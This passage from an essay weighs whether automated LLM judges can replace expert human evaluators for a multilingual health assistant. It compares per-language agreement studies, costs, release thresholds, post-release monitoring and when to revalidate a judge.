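A low-risk tool needs much less evidence. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which draws on 30 experts, covers AI tools for low- and middle-income countries. For testing a system's answers, the minimum is 30 to 50 typical cases, at least one safety measure, and a pass mark that the team sets before deployment. If a team tests 50 randomly chosen cases, at least 48 would have to be acceptable for it to be confident that the true score is above 85%. A set this small is better for detecting a system that fails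 often than for confirming a high score.

For health advice, an automated judge has to be checked against experts in each language. *HealMed* compared a judge's scores with those of medical experts, on a scale from 1 to 5, for answers to 15 questions per language. The judge came within one point of the experts on 95.6% of answers in Thai, 88.9% in Chinese and 64.4% in Japanese. Concordance, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, was 0.77, 0.56 and 0.11 respectively. The samples are small, but a company that checked the judge only in Thai would not have learned that it agreed poorly with experts in Japanese.

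Ruling out a rare, severe harm is the hardest decision to automate. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models gave in to pressure from simulated emergency patients. A panel of three automated judges agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians on whether the models gave in, with kappas of 0.94 and 0.96. But one clinician classified 5 of the 95 conversations as "avoidance" and the other classified 10, while the panel classified none. A judge that never recognizes a type of failure will report no cases of it, however many answers it reads.

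If the company knows which harm it is looking for, it can measure how often the judge catches it. Suppose the judge catches 10 of 20 examples of a dangerous dosing error. Its true detection rate could then be as low as 30%, so to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the company would have to find no such error in about 10,000 answers, instead of the 3,000 needed if experts read them all. The judge's verdicts would cost $200, and if it wrongly flagged 1% of answers, experts could check those for $1,200. The $1,400 total is far below the $36,000 that experts would charge to read 3,000 answers, but the company would need 10,000 suitable questions, and the result would cover only that harm.

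After release, a judge can monitor the assistant every day. Evaluating 1,000 answers costs $20, and a sudden fall in the score is useful evidence that quality has dropped, even if the score is wrong. However, the score falls less when the judge is weak. If the true share of acceptable answers drops from 90% to 85%, Judge A's score drops by about 4 points and Judge B's by only about 2. The company should set its alarm threshold to account for this and have experts label a small random sample each month.

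### An average can hide a failing language

The company has to decide on release separately for each of the six languages, because an average can hide a low score in one of them. Suppose the assistant scores 92% in five languages and 65% in Telugu. The plain average is 87.5%, which is above the bar. If the company weights each language by its number of users, and Telugu speakers are 2% of users, the average rises to 91.5%, although more than a third of the answers Telugu speakers receive are bad.

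Averages can also leave out the languages with the weakest evidence. In the ten-language government exercise, Vij and colleagues warn that the headline figures may omit languages whose tests were only partly translated. They also report that results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. If that means percentage points, a model that scored 95% in English could have scored 80% in another language, which is below the company's bar.

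A smaller problem is that six separate decisions allow more chances for error. If the assistant were just below the bar in all six languages, and each test had a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of a wrong release in at least one language would be 14%. The company can use a stricter test in each language or recheck any narrow pass.

### The case for replacing evaluators

For many languages, the realistic alternative to automated evaluation is no evaluation. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, studied how people in 24 countries use language models in law, journalism and education. None of the AI companies they spoke with had evaluated harms in many countries at once. A company could have an automated judge evaluate 1,000 answers in another language for $20, the same day it has the questions.

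Withholding a good assistant also does harm. If the company never releases the assistant because it cannot find Telugu-speaking doctors to evaluate it, some people will go without useful advice. Always requiring expert evaluation would do the most harm to speakers of the languages with the fewest experts.

Automated judges were also more consistent than clinicians in the Rwandan study. Repeated runs of the same judge had a weighted kappa of 0.90, while pairs of clinicians averaged 0.32. The judges cost at most $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician. Clinicians favoured answers written by other clinicians much more strongly than the judges favoured answers from their own model families. Williams and colleagues add that medicine often has no agreed correct answer, so a judge that disagrees with clinicians may sometimes be right.

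Automated judges can come close to experts when the criteria are explicit. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge and trained annotators checked a model's replies against 3,864 specific criteria in English and Chinese. They agreed on 95.4% of the criteria overall and at least 91% in every category, though the test covered only one model's replies. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge and physicians used the same four categories to sort an AI system's replies to real patients about surgery. They agreed on 93.1% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.85, and the judge was neither more lenient nor stricter overall.

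### The case for keeping them

Kim objects that high agreement does not show that a judge measures what people measure. A judge might give higher scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. If most good answers include that recommendation and most bad ones don't, the judge's scores will agree with the experts' until a new version of the system adds it to every answer. Agreement can also vary greatly depending on the quality being judged. Kim cites a study of empathy in which weighted kappa between experts and judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects.

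The Rwandan study found similar variation. The clinicians and judges scored each answer on 11 criteria, such as accuracy, missing information and understanding of the local context. Williams and colleagues called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very probably within 0.2 points of theirs on a five-point scale. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria, and a weighted panel of judges was equivalent on five.

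All the judges failed on demographic bias, giving almost every answer a perfect score while the clinicians saw bias in some. A monitoring system built on these judges would have reported no demographic bias. The judges' consistency makes this worse, because they repeat the same mistake in every run. On average, the judges agreed with one another (weighted kappa of 0.53) much more than with the clinicians (0.22).

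These results probably understate what a judge can do, because Williams and colleagues used simple instructions without Rwandan medical guidelines, and stronger models have appeared since. But the equivalence test compared average scores, so a judge could pass it while misjudging many individual answers.

Mistakes also do more damage where people have fewer alternatives. Popken and Raman found that people in poorer countries often use language models for more ambitious tasks, sometimes in place of a lawyer or teacher. Someone who lives far from a clinic may have nobody to check a wrong dose. If the automated judge is also weakest in that person's language, they are among those most likely to receive a bad answer that it accepted.

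### Why the results differ

The conflicting studies are easier to reconcile when we look at what the judges had to decide. *MATRI* (2026) tested a multilingual assistant for maternal health. Three medical professionals agreed moderately on whether its answers were correct (a weighted kappa of 0.45), but barely on how well the answers communicated (0.14). The automated judge agreed with them even less on communication (0.05).

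| Source | What the judge decided | Result against people |
|---|---|---|
| *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* | Whether a reply met each specific criterion | 95.4% agreement |
| *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* | Which of four categories a reply belonged to | 93.1% agreement, kappa 0.85 |
| *HealMed* | Five broad qualities, scored 1 to 5 | Concordance of 0.11 to 0.77 |
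| Williams and colleagues | 11 broad qualities, scored 1 to 5 | Equivalent on 4 of 11 |
| *MATRI* | Quality of communication, scored 1 to 3 | Weighted kappa 0.05 |

The measures differ, so the table cannot be used to rank the judges. It does suggest that judges do better with narrow questions than with broad ones, such as how well an answer communicates. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, reaches a similar conclusion. It also notes that few datasets contain many examples of serious harm, and that most studies cover one task and do not test the judge during live clinical work.

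Evaluation with narrow questions still needs experts. Someone has to decide that an answer about a child's fever must mention the signs of dehydration, and has to know what a family in rural Telangana can do about them. Replacing human evaluators with automated ones therefore shifts some of the human work from reading answers to writing criteria.

Kim's method combines human labels with the judge's scores, which puts it between full human evaluation and relying on the judge alone. Teams more often check a judge once, discard the labels and rely on the judge from then on. Kim's method doesn't require the judge to measure exactly what people measure, but the company has to keep paying for new labels. Collecting 200 labels a month in each of six languages would cost $172,800 a year, compared with $864,000 for full human evaluation.

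### Is a weak check better than none?

Even a poor automated judge is better than nothing for catching very bad systems. If only half of the assistant's Swahili answers were acceptable, Judge B would rate 72.5% of them acceptable, which is still low enough to stop the release. Williams and colleagues suggest that panels of judges could screen out grossly unsuitable models.

Near the bar, the benefit depends on whether the company knows the judge's error rates. Suppose 80% or 90% of the assistant's answers are acceptable, with equal probability. Judge B would rate about 86% or 90.5% of them acceptable. If the company compares that score with 85%, the assistant passes either way, so the test affects the company's confidence but not its decision. If the company knows from human labels that Judge B reports 88.3% for an assistant at the bar, it can tell the two cases apart about 98% of the time,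 as long as the error rates are accurate.

A weak check can be worse than none. With no test results, the company might release the Swahili version to a few clinics first, or tell users that nobody has tested it. It could skip both precautions if it saw a reported score of 86%.

A company can usually run at least a small human evaluation instead of relying on an unchecked automated judge. Two experts can label 50 answers for $600. If they accept only 35, the true acceptance rate is probably between 56% and 81%, and the company knows not to release the assistant. If nobody qualified can label even 50 answers, the company should doubt whether it can support a health service in that language.

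### What organizations do and what official rules require

Organizations that already run such services use automated judges to extend expert review. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed teams in health, law and public services, who described expert review as slow and costly but unavoidable when mistakes are serious. At Intelehealth, which provides remote medical care, physicians used to review most of the AI's diagnoses and treatment suggestions. It is now starting to use judges trained on those reviews.

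Intelehealth also tracks how often doctors edit or override the AI, so it regularly gets human judgments of the AI's output at little extra cost. The company doesn't get such judgments because its assistant replies directly to patients.

Digital Green's FarmerChat, which advises about 1.6 million farmers in six countries, shows why evaluation continues after release. Agricultural experts review real conversations and feed their ratings back to the developers. With further training, the share of correct information that the system retrieved on one test of crop advice rose from 0.26 to more than 0.5, though it improved much less for some crops than for others. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* concludes that the test has to keep expanding to cover new crops, places, languages and high-stakes topics.

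Organizations that used the playbook asked to see how others had applied it. In response, the Center for Global Development published *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*, which introduces a set of case studies.

The government institutes in the ten-language exercise also favour combining human and automated evaluation. Vij and colleagues call the judge model promising as a baseline but consider human oversight necessary, especially when an answer mixes a warning with harmful content. They recommend testing several judge models, wordings and instruction languages, and automatically flagging borderline cases for human review.

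Laws and official guidance leave most of the choice to developers. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and to monitor them afterwards. Whether a health assistant counts as high-risk depends on its purpose, for instance whether it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has a voluntary risk management framework that advises developers to show that an AI system is valid and reliable, document the limits of their tests, and consult subject experts and affected communities where necessary. Neither document sets a rate at which an automated judge must agree with human evaluators before it can replace them.

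At India's AI summit in February 2026, leading AI companies voluntarily committed to strengthening evaluation across languages and local contexts. A company acting on this commitment still has to choose its own evaluators, release threshold and margin of error. Recording these choices before the first results arrive makes it harder to lower the threshold for a version that narrowly fails.

### When to check the judge again

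A judge's error rates are measured on particular answers at a particular time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how accurate fine-tuned judges are when the models they evaluate improve. They trained three small models to choose the correct answer from a pair, using answers from older models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems. They then tested these judges on answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%.

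Every judge was less accurate on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points depending on the model and the training method. Outdated training was part of the cause, since judges trained on the newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them than judges trained on the older ones. Harder pairs could also explain some of the drop, because a stronger model may make subtler mistakes. The newer judges did fairly well on the older answers too, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on those answers.

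The judges also did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training, even when the answers came from the same models. A judge trained on questions about diabetes may therefore do worse on questions about pregnancy.

Singh and colleagues tested trained judges on mathematics and general knowledge, so their figures don't predict the loss for a judge that only follows instructions, or for one working in Telugu. A loss of this size would not always change the release decision. If the share of bad answers that Judge A rejects fell from 85% to 79%, its estimate for the assistant with 80% acceptable answers would rise from 81.8% to 83.0%, which is still too low for release. Judge B's margin is too small to absorb a similar loss.

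The table lists changes that should prompt the company to check the judge again, with illustrative costs for one language.

| What has changed | What the company should do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, instructions or settings | Run the new judge on 200 labelled answers that nobody used to improve it | $4 |
| The assistant's model or instructions | Have experts label 50 random new answers, and more if the judge's errors have increased | $600 |
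| The users, such as Telugu speakers abroad | Recruit evaluators who know the new setting and label 200 answers | $2,400 |
| The topics, such as a new mental health service | Label 100 answers on the new topic | $1,200 |
| Medical guidelines or local services | Update the rubric and reference answers, then relabel the affected cases | Depends on the number of cases |

A company that buys access to its judge may not notice when the provider changes the model. It can guard against this by using a fixed version where the provider offers one and by running the judge on the same 200 answers every week. If many more verdicts change than in earlier repeat runs, the company should find out why before it uses the new scores.

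Fifty labels are enough for a first warning about a new version of the assistant. If Judge A still agrees with the experts 97% of the time, it will differ from them on five or more of the 50 answers only about 2% of the time. If its agreement rate has fallen to 88%, the chance rises to about 73%. The company could therefore buy a full validation set whenever it finds five or more disagreements. It should also buy one when there are fewer but the judge's score is close to the level needed for release, because a sample this small can easily miss a smaller decline.
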